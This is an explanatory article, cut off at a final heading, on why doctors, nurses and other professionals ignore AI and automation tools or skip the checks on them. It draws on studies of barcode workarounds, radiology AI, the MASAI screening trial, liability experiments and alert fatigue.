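# Why professionals ignore AI tools or skip the checks on them, and how organisations keep oversight working

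## Why checking costs time and what people do when time is short

Doctors, social workers, programmers and lawyers use AI tools for part of their daily work, and the tools make mistakes. Employers, developers and legislators have responded with safeguards, which are rules, prompts, filters or review steps meant to stop a tool from causing harm. Many safeguards rely on human oversight, in which a person monitors the AI system and has the power to correct, reject or stop what it does. Oversight takes time. The extra time or effort a safeguard demands of the user is its friction, and a safeguard that works in theory can fail because busy people will not tolerate it.

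Suppose a hospital doctor has six patients to send home and thirty minutes left in the shift. An AI tool has drafted a discharge letter for each patient, and the drafts read well. Hospital policy requires the doctor to compare every draft with the patient's record before signing, which takes about eight minutes a letter, or forty-eight minutes for all six. Writing each letter without the tool would take twelve minutes. The doctor can stay late, keep some patients waiting, or sign after a glance. Signing after a glance usually causes no visible harm, because most of the drafts are right.

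Under this kind of pressure, some professionals ignore the tool's output or drop the tool altogether, while others use the output without the review that should go with it. The same shortage of time can produce both responses, even though one group seems to trust the tool too little and the other too much. People leave out whichever step they can omit and still finish. When the AI does the work in the person's place, as with the letters, that step is the review, which is why programmers may approve an AI's commands out of habit. Using the tool becomes the extra step when its result arrives on top of work that the professional must do anyway. Radiologists who read the scan themselves, for example, can save time by neglecting the AI's reading.

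A longer check can also push people from one group to the other. If the comparison takes eight minutes, the tool still saves the doctor four minutes a letter. If the hospital adds a five-minute second reading, a doctor who follows the policy takes longer than a colleague who writes by hand. Conscientious doctors then have a reason to abandon the tool, and less conscientious ones are more tempted to sign letters without reading them.

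### Misuse and disuse

Research on this problem long predates current AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed studies of automation and gave the field four terms: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or decide wrongly. Skipping the check on a tool is one kind of misuse. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, which includes ignoring an AI tool. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

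Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, compare well-known cases of relying on automation too much and too little. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats both errors as results of a single choice between automated and manual operation. An operator may not notice that there is a choice, or may misjudge the value of either option.

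People often have a good reason for not using an automated tool. Parasuraman and Riley traced much of this disuse to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who forget how rare the dangerous condition is. If a condition is present in 10 of 10,000 cases, an alarm that catches all ten but also goes off in 5% of the harmless cases will give about 500 false alarms. About 98% of its warnings will be false, so a person who ignores one will usually be right.

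Misuse can come from haste, but also from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This bias leads people to follow incorrect advice and to miss problems that the tool did not flag, according to a short review of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026). Even after reading every line, the doctor with the discharge letters might sign a draft that contains a wrong dose, or overlook an allergy because the draft leaves it out. More time would help people who skip the check because they are too busy, but it may do little for those who check and still defer to the machine.

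### Efficiency, thoroughness and the rare emergency

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel regards shortcuts as a normal part of work. In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel (2013) writes that people and organisations practically always trade the time and effort they spend preparing an activity against what they spend doing it. This is the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO), and nobody can maximise both efficiency and thoroughness at once. Hollnagel lists working rules people use to cut back on thoroughness, such as "Normally OK, no need to check" and "Will be checked by someone else".

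Shortcuts can save real time. In one of Hollnagel's examples, air traffic controllers used a clipped, non-standard phrase that took 3.0 seconds to say over the radio, while the standard one took 4.7. With about 14 transmissions per arriving aircraft and 50 arrivals an hour, saving one second per transmission frees more than eleven minutes of radio time every hour. In another example, from a 1931 book on industrial accidents, a circular-saw operator lost a thumb pushing a board past the blade by hand instead of with the required push stick. He had done the job this way about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times, without injury. Hollnagel argues that the same habit produced all the successes and the one failure, and that organisations tend to demand thoroughness only after a shortcut has gone wrong.

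In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants but includes examples from aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. This usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Uneventful monitoring is poor preparation for taking over because skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice at the controls. By the time the operator takes over, something has already gone wrong and unusual actions are necessary, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter load than average. In manually run plants, operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly from monitoring doesn't have that time.

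Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Managers had tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a written log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often to keep the operator alert would destroy trust in it. More fundamentally, Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than the operator.

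The same paper describes both forms of disengagement. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, the night shift switched the process to manual unless management was present. Bainbridge connected this with the importance of skill to a worker's confidence and status, so time pressure is not the only reason people stop using automation. Bainbridge also reported a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. Operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload, so anyone in that situation would do well to ignore the tool.

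*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. An agent's user must finish a job while supervising the agent, which produces material faster than a person can meaningfully review. Vendors tell users to double-check the results, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that vendors give them almost no way to do so. This is a position paper that draws on other people's findings, and some of its evidence on fading skills is early. But the conflict between doing the job and supervising the machine is already established, since nurses have faced a version of it for two decades.

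### How nurses get round the barcode scanner

Many hospitals use barcodes to prevent medication errors. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, a computer compares both with the prescription, and a mismatch sets off an alert. This safeguard doesn't involve AI, but it is relevant here because it takes time at every use, and the nurses who use it have many patients waiting.

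*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes a study of five American hospitals. The researchers shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and read the systems' logs. They found 15 types of workaround, meaning unofficial ways of getting work done that avoid a required step. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts and scanners, or wore them on their belts, so they could scan the barcodes without going to the patients. Some carried several patients' scanned medicines on one cart. Others muted the alarms to avoid disturbing people who were asleep.

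On the same wards, some nurses ignored the tool by giving drugs without scanning them, and some scanned the drug but skipped the check that should accompany the scan, trusting the machine without reading the label or looking at the wristband. Koppel and colleagues listed this false sense of security as one of 31 causes. Many of the others were faults in equipment or organisation, such as torn labels, chewed wristbands, dead batteries, carts too big for the room and too few staff.

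Logs from four of the hospitals covered 307,698 administrations of medicine in one month. In 10.3% of them, the nurse made an override, which means setting aside an alert or recommendation and here included recording the drug without a confirming scan. In more than three-quarters of the medication overrides that the researchers could classify, the stated reason was that the scan had failed. Only 35 out of 31,772 were attributed to scanning being slower or harder than other methods. This is weak evidence that haste was rare, because few people will record that they were in a hurry. The logs also don't reveal workarounds such as scanning a barcode taped to a doorjamb, which look like normal scans.

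Direct observation gives a higher figure and a clearer link with workload. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues had trained observers accompany 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals through 5,793 administrations. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the observers were recording. At least one workaround occurred in 62.7% of administrations. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when nurses had six or more patients each as when they had five or fewer. This is less than a 5.6-fold increase in frequency. If 40% of administrations on a quiet ward involved a workaround, for example, the figure on a busy ward would be about 79%. Nurses' experience made no significant difference. The workload estimate has a wide margin, from 2.9 to 10.8, and the four hospitals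 differed in staffing and much else, so some of the effect may come from other differences between them.

An earlier analysis of the same observations, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), found about three times the odds of a medication error when the nurse had used a workaround. Most of the errors were omitted doses. The study design cannot separate the effect of the workaround from that of the rushed round in which it took place.

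Not every workaround is careless. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, observed 91 shifts or parts of shifts in two Australian hospitals and saw nurses leave the computer cart outside the rooms of infectious patients to avoid spreading germs. Other workarounds were responses to time pressure. At one hospital, the system displayed an alert for late medicines beside the patient's name, where colleagues could easily see whose patient it was, and nurses saw the alert as a sign of failure. Some entered a drug as "delayed" to make the alert disappear. Colleagues said that nurses on one ward with a reputation for avoiding workarounds often worked through their breaks and stayed late.

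### When a check pays

Four quantities decide whether a check is worth making. Let c be its cost, p the chance that the output contains an error, d the chance that the check catches the error, and L the loss if nobody does. Without the check, the average loss is p × L. With it, the person spends c and still suffers the errors that slip through, for a total of c + p × (1 − d) × L. The second sum is smaller, and the check pays, when

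c < p × d × L.

In a hypothetical case, 1% of an AI tool's outputs contain an error, a check catches half of these errors, and each missed error takes the worker 300 minutes to repair and explain. The check then saves the worker an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 300 = 1.5 minutes per output, so it isn't worth the worker's time if it takes two minutes. But a missed error also harms patients, clients and colleagues. If the total loss to everyone is equivalent to 3,000 minutes of work, the same two-minute check saves an average of 15 minutes.

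So workers who bear little of the loss will check too little, even if they reason perfectly. In this example, any check that takes between 1.5 and 15 minutes benefits everyone as a group but leaves the person doing it worse off. An employer can narrow the gap by making the check quicker or more accurate, or by counting the time as part of the job. Making the worker answer for more of the damage also helps in theory, since the two-minute check breaks even at 400 minutes of personal loss. The Australian nurses show the problems with that remedy. They already expected blame if a workaround ended in an incident, and one spoke of being "hung out to dry". Yet an incident may never happen, while a late medicine shows on the screen the same morning. Fear of blame also made nurses reluctant to talk about workarounds, which keeps managers from learning which steps fail. Time pressure discourages checking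 further, because c is the value of whatever else the person would do with those two minutes, and that is highest at the end of a shift.

People will also stop doing a check that seldom catches anything. On the same figures, a worker finds on average one error in every 200 checks, which take 400 minutes. About six workers in ten will find nothing in their first hundred checks. They will have spent the time and seen no benefit, and many will conclude that errors are rarer than they are.

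People will sometimes be right to stop checking. If a better tool makes one error in a thousand, a check saves everyone together only 1.5 minutes on average, less than the two minutes it takes. Bainbridge's point about vigilance is that people who almost never find an error stop looking properly, and if d falls to 25% as a result, the saving drops to 45 seconds. The formula leaves out the practice that checking gives a person who may one day have to take over. With a loss of 30,000 minutes, even this weak check would save 7.5 minutes on average and be worth making, but it would still miss three errors in four. Human attention is poorly suited to catching unlikely faults of that kind. Bainbridge wanted an automatic alarm to watch for them, and then asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working.

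## Radiologists who ignored two of three AI tools

Radiology, the diagnosis of disease from medical images, accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine. But buying a tool doesn't guarantee that it will affect diagnoses. At one American hospital, radiologists in three departments routinely opened the AI's results, but in two of the departments those results rarely changed what they wrote.

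*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes a study of 40 radiologists at a large teaching hospital in a major city, which the researchers call Urbanside. Starting in January 2019, they spent ten months and more than 500 hours watching the radiologists work. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews, most of them short conversations during the working day. Many of the radiologists were teaching trainees and explained their reasoning aloud, so the researchers could often hear why someone accepted or rejected a result.

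Each department had its own tool. In chest imaging, the software circled possible lung nodules (small spots that may be cancer) on CT scans. In breast imaging, it marked tissue on mammograms that it classified as malignant. In children's imaging, it used an X-ray of the hand to estimate how mature a child's skeleton was. This estimate helps doctors decide whether to treat delayed growth with hormones. All three tools used neural networks and gave no reasons for their results. Published studies had found them about as accurate as radiologists.

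Following regulators' guidelines, the hospital had radiologists reach their own judgement before they looked at the AI's. This safeguards against automation bias, because they can't rely on a result they haven't seen, and laboratory experiments have tested the same idea. But it also makes the tool an extra step after the reading. Radiologists lose a few seconds when the AI's result matches their own, and have to decide whether to look again when it doesn't. In all three departments, the results differed in most of the cases that the researchers observed.

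### One rule in three departments

A chest scan contains hundreds of small white circles, most of them normal vessels or bone. The lung specialists followed each suspicious circle from slice to slice, because one that continues is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly may be a nodule. They often worried that they had missed something. When the AI tool marked a spot they had passed over, they scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans, and they regularly changed their minds. One radiologist, faced with three marks he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another could not get the tool to load. She messaged the technician, then phoned, and worked on a different case while she waited. She reluctantly finished without the tool only after she learned of a technical fault.

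The breast specialists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Their tool marked many places that they had already judged harmless, such as scars or calcium deposits that had not changed for years. Glancing at these marks and dismissing them added work, and one specialist called the tool "just another step for me to do". The tool hardly ever saved work either, because a radiologist who was worried about a patch of tissue would not cancel a biopsy just because the software hadn't marked it.

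To assess bone age, radiologists compared the X-ray with a textbook that shows a typical hand for each year of age. They did seven or eight of these evaluations a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses, and considered them simple. The software had already entered its own estimate in the report when they opened the case. They had welcomed the tool, but its estimates roughly matched theirs in only about a third of cases. It also gave ages in years and months, which is more precise than the textbook allows, and nobody could tell where the months came from. One radiologist put a boy's bone age between eight and nine, while the software put it close to ten. She checked the X-ray and the book again, found nothing new and kept her estimate.

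A pre-filled result might lead to the opposite error, accepting the AI's figure without checking it, because anyone in a hurry can leave it there. The paper is not entirely consistent about whether this happened. Its detailed findings describe radiologists who rarely adopted the AI's figure, but its introduction and discussion describe staff in the breast and bone-age departments as either ignoring the AI or accepting it without much reflection. Lebovitz and colleagues don't report how often a pre-filled age stayed in the report unaltered, so some radiologists may also have skipped the check.

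Lebovitz and colleagues call the lung specialists' way of working "engaged augmentation". The professional relates the AI's result to their own judgement and is willing to revise that judgement, even if they end up overruling the AI. In "unengaged augmentation", the professional opens the result but doesn't work through it, which they consider much closer to automation than to collaboration. That comparison fits professionals who accept results blindly, but a radiologist who ignores every result is in effect working without AI, with the added step of opening the result.

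### Why the lung specialists looked closer

The paper's main explanation is opacity, meaning that users cannot see why a tool produced a result. In all three departments, an unexplained disagreement with the tool left radiologists less certain. But the three tools were about equally opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why one department behaved differently. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that the lung specialists coped by investigating the AI's results. A second look at a CT scan can turn up new evidence because the scan offers many views of the same spot, while a hand X-ray is one flat picture that shows the same thing each time.

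Time pressure is an alternative explanation, and Lebovitz and colleagues list it as a factor. It fits the breast department well, but the lung specialists were also overstretched and still spent the extra minutes. In the bone-age department, the evaluation was quick and radiologists looked again when the figures differed, but this didn't help them. Lack of time probably made neglect worse without being the only cause.

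False marks are another possible reason the radiologists ignored two of the tools. The breast specialists had spent years checking marks that led nowhere and had learned to expect nothing from the next one. Parasuraman and Riley described this reasonable response to false alarms in 1997. Yet the lung tool also circled many extra spots, some of them bits of normal bone, and the specialists using it kept checking them because occasionally one was real.

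The tools also differed in how much they added to what each group could do alone. Lung specialists were afraid of overlooking nodules, and their tool was built to find them. Breast specialists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to spot it, and their tool marked a location without helping them decide. The bone-age radiologists felt little need for help. This explanation fits all three departments better than the rival ones, but it remains a guess because the departments differed in patients, images, tools and workload. A better test would change one of these at a time, for instance by giving some breast specialists twice as long per case.

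Explanations may not be enough to overcome the opacity of AI tools. At Urbanside, the algorithm behind the bone-age tool could have produced maps of the image areas that influenced its estimate, but the hospital had not installed that feature. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 9 to 11 percentage points, and explanations did not correct this. Those clinicians made the opposite mistake, trusting a bad tool, so the result doesn't refute Lebovitz and colleagues. It suggests that people can read an explanation and still be unable to tell a good result from a bad one.

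Nobody knows whether ignoring the AI harmed patients at Urbanside, because the researchers had no full record of what happened to those patients later. In one case, a breast specialist called a woman back for more images because of a suspicious area that the tool had not marked. A colleague then judged the area benign. Following the AI might have spared her a second visit, but even that is uncertain without her later medical history.

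*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a more recent comparison from Singapore, includes readings in which radiologists and the AI disagreed. The AI was right in 55% of 319 such readings by consultants and 67% of 838 by junior residents. Consultants would therefore have been wrong in 45% of their disagreements if they had always sided with the AI, and in 55% if they had always ignored it. These figures don't apply to routine screening. Most of the readers' errors in these disagreements were missed cancers, so the test images must have contained far more cancer than radiologists see in a normal day's work. When cancer is rare, a much larger share of disagreements will come from false marks.

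### When the AI takes a reading away

The Urbanside fieldwork is now seven years old. Since then, some breast-screening programmes have begun to use AI earlier, before a radiologist reads the scan, to decide how much human attention it should get. This is possible in Europe because two radiologists normally read every mammogram, so a programme can drop one of the readings.

The best evidence comes from the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also flagged roughly the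 top 1% of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was obviously false.

MASAI kept only part of the Urbanside rule. Radiologists read the images before switching on the marks on suspicious spots, but they could see the risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to influence the radiologists and called this a beneficial bias. Knowing the score should help radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and overlook fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

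The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a scan that seemed clear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published these results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with the earlier figures, and its interval cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

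| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The AI group had 82 interval cancers, against 93 in the double-reading group. This difference, which ecancer presents as a 12% reduction, could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse than double reading. It did so by a small margin, but it did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

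The 76 extra cancers found at screening also far exceed the drop of 11 in interval cancers. Some of these extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of very early, non-invasive cancer, which is reassuring, but only later screening rounds can show how much the women benefited.

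Radiologists in MASAI had to reject most of the AI's warnings, just as the breast specialists at Urbanside did. The software gave 3,800 scans a score of 10, but screening found only 338 cancers in the whole group, so at least 91% of those scans came from women in whom screening found no cancer. Even among the 655 scans it flagged as extra high risk, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that the final decision should stay with a radiologist. It also means that the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms left a lot of room for judgement.

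Three features of the MASAI trial may help explain why its radiologists apparently did not fall into the habit of dismissing everything. The software marked suspicious spots only on scans with a score of 8 or more, about three in ten by design, so radiologists could read most scans without any marks to check. The arrangement also saved them nearly half of their readings, and they could learn how recalled women's tests turned out. The gain in cancers found rose from about 20% in an analysis of the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become better at using the AI, and may have trusted it more as their recalls proved right. This is plausible, but the rise could also be chance, and the trial was not designed to separate these explanations.

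Feedback matters because even a helpful tool finds an extra cancer only occasionally. An extra 76 cancers among 53,043 women screened is about one in 700. If the tool at Urbanside had been this helpful, a breast specialist with 100 patients a day would have found about one extra cancer every seven working days. Without learning what happened to patients, that specialist could easily have concluded that the tool was useless.

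MASAI was limited to one country, one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and fourteen of its sixteen radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening scans. But other programmes have reported similar results. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) cites results from Denmark, where AI-assisted reading cut radiologists' reading workload by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5% while finding about one more cancer per 1,000 women. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) describes a British trial in which replacing the second radiologist with AI cut reading by 46% with equivalent accuracy.

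Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, addressed neglect by not letting any radiologist dismiss an AI warning alone. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the scan went to a consensus conference even if both radiologists had passed it. This takes more staff time than MASAI's arrangement.

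### Separate jobs for the radiologist and the AI

In July 2025, the cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar argued in the journal *Radiology* that hospitals should stop having AI and radiologists work on the same task. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes three alternatives. In the first, AI does an early part of the job, such as gathering the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist interprets the images first and AI writes the report. In the third, AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Topol and Rajpurkar prefer the third arrangement.

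Part of the case for separating the work of AI and doctors comes from an experiment with 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026) summarises a talk in which Rajpurkar described it. The AI did better than 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of how well a reader distinguishes diseased from healthy cases. Yet giving them its results did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave those results too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure, but its advice made radiologists perform worse when it was uncertain. Rajpurkar therefore proposed that AI should read the cases in which it is confident and doctors should read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

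Radiologists also neglect AI in an experiment, away from a hospital's daily queue, which strengthens the Urbanside findings. But the same experiment complicates measuring the value of AI in the Urbanside order. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) points out that 35 of the radiologists received AI help on a second review of the same 50 cases, so any change in their answers combines the effect of the AI with the effect of looking twice. The lung specialists' changes of mind are ambiguous for the same reason, since a prompt to re-examine a random spot might also have turned up some nodules.

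The main objection to dividing cases between AI and radiologists is that nobody has shown it is safe to let AI report some scans alone. MASAI tested a mild form of case allocation, using AI to decide how many radiologists read each scan, but a radiologist still read every one. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* stresses that neither MASAI nor the British trial supports leaving AI to report scans alone. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) reviewed 21 studies, of which 18 used existing data and only one was a randomised trial. None measured whether patients fared better. The review advises against using a negative AI result alone to rule out disease.

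*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers whether British hospitals, which are short of radiologists, could let AI clear normal chest X-rays alone. Someone would first have to define "normal" and decide how many missed abnormalities to accept in return for fewer false alarms. British law has not settled who is accountable when the software makes a mistake. If no doctor sees the cleared images, hospitals need another safeguard, such as regular audits of a sample. Without one, the software could fail unnoticed, as Bainbridge warned of alarms, and this could affect thousands of patients a week. Trainees would also see fewer normal images, which could add to the loss of skill that some researchers fear among doctors who use AI.

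Radiologists are reluctant to give up control over the diagnosis. In *From resistance to reliance*, a 2026 interview study, 15 of 18 radiologists stressed the need for human control, and nine said they would accept full responsibility for errors involving AI. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) warns of "moral injury" to doctors who must give up control to a system they know is imperfect. Professional self-interest may play a part in these views, since people seldom volunteer to give up the core of their job. But anyone would have reason to object to being held responsible for decisions they don't control, and that is a real possibility as long as the law is unclear.

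Hospitals that keep AI as an assistant have other ways to deal with staff ignoring it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* describes a study of Danish hospitals in which clinicians often chose to judge first and consult the AI afterwards, because they wanted the diagnosis to remain their own. One radiology department encouraged staff to record where they disagreed with the AI and then discussed the patterns together. This gives radiologists some of the feedback that Urbanside lacked, though the article has no figures on whether diagnoses improved.

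Managers can also track how often each radiologist agrees with the tool. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI executive, told Knowable Magazine that someone should talk to a radiologist who accepts 99 out of 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate. Agreement is a crude signal, because two independent readers will agree on most healthy patients anyway. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), which covers 53,880 scans for blood clots in the lungs, also uses a more direct measure, whether the radiologist's cursor hovered over the AI's prediction.

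### Liability for overruling the AI

The breast specialists at Urbanside dismissed the AI's marks with few immediate consequences for themselves, but that could change if a patient sued. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

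Participants judged radiologists less harshly when told about the AI's errors. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results are wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to one-third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI is always right until they see its error rates.

The order of work also matters to jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reported in March 2026 on a second experiment by the same group, in which 282 participants considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both before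 and after. These were written scenarios, and real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the percentages are not a forecast of verdicts. Still, a gap this large gives hospitals a legal reason to keep the independent first reading, even though that reading prevents the AI from saving time.

Fear of a lawsuit can also push radiologists towards unnecessary caution. Grayson Baird, an author of both studies, argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because it will count against them if they turn out to be wrong. Patients then face extra tests and anxiety. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer can later obtain a warning that the radiologist rejected. In MASAI, radiologists declined to recall about 400 of the 655 women with an extra-high-risk flag. An American radiologist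 sued over such a decision would want the jury to know how often these flags are false.

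## Hospital alerts about drugs and sepsis

Hospital alerts appear while staff are doing other work, whereas the radiologists at Urbanside opened the AI's results after finishing their own reading. When a doctor orders a drug, software in the electronic health record compares the order with the patient's allergies and other medicines. If it finds a listed conflict, it warns the doctor, who can change the order or override the warning. Other alerts, such as reminders that a vaccination is due, appear when someone opens a patient's record.

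Hospitals also use alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids lower the risk of death. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes an older kind of sepsis alert at an American community hospital, which popped up whenever a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation throughout the body and one for a failing organ. Newer systems use a machine-learning model to turn vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a risk score, and send an alert when the score passes a threshold.

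Most of these alerts do not change what staff do. After many false or irrelevant warnings, people pay less attention to the next one, a decline called alert fatigue.

### The arithmetic of rare conditions

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition. An alert catches 80% of them, which is 16 patients, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98. Of the 114 alerts, only 16, or 14%, are correct.

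Such an alert may still be useful. If staff take five minutes to look into each one, they spend 570 minutes on all 114, or about 36 minutes for every patient who has the condition. That is worth the time if the patient would otherwise have gone untreated, but not if the doctor had already started treatment.

The hospital can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more patients. Suppose the stricter alert wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients and catches 60% of sick ones. It goes off 61 times, and 12 of those alerts (20%) are correct. Staff have about half as many alerts to handle, but missed patients double from four to eight.

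### What an override rate measures

Override rates for drug-interaction alerts are consistently above 90%, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026), a review of research up to March 2024. Rates for alerts in general vary more. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a range of 49% to 96%.

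Overriding a warning can be the right decision. For example, a patient may have taken the same two drugs together for three years, with regular blood tests to catch any harm. The software warns about the combination at every renewal, and the doctor is right to override it each time. Doctors also know things about their patients that aren't in the record. Sometimes they respond to a warning by ordering an extra test, but still prescribe the drug. The log records all of these decisions in the same way as a careless click.

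Most overrides are harmless, but some cause harm. Ancker and colleagues note that earlier studies linked overrides to medication errors and even deaths. The override rate doesn't show which overrides were harmful, so someone has to compare individual overrides with the patients' records, which is slow when a clinic produces hundreds of thousands of alerts.

### Workload or repetition

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they can sort and miss the useful warnings among the useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond to a new alert but gradually stop noticing it. The remedy for overload is to send fewer uninformative alerts, and the remedy for desensitisation is to retire old alerts or change how they look.

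The study used records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary-care clinics in and around New York between January 2010 and June 2013. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders, but acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%.

Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year were no less likely to accept alerts, but the likelihood of accepting any one reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more.

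About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders went with a 10% fall in acceptance. Low acceptance may also cause some of the repetition, because a reminder that the clinician declines is likely to come back at the next visit.

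Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation, but they could follow only six newly introduced reminders, which is too few to rule it out. The response to just one of these peaked early and then fell. That reminder was about flu vaccination for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

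The workload result is also limited, because annual visits measure how much a clinician works at the organisation, not how rushed they are. A part-time doctor can be as rushed on a given afternoon as a full-time one, and the records held no information about time pressure or interruptions. Observers of barcode scanning in Dutch hospitals counted each nurse's patients on the day of observation and found a strong link between workload and workarounds. The New York data are a good reason to cut repeated alerts, but they don't show that rushing is harmless.

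### What doctors and nurses report

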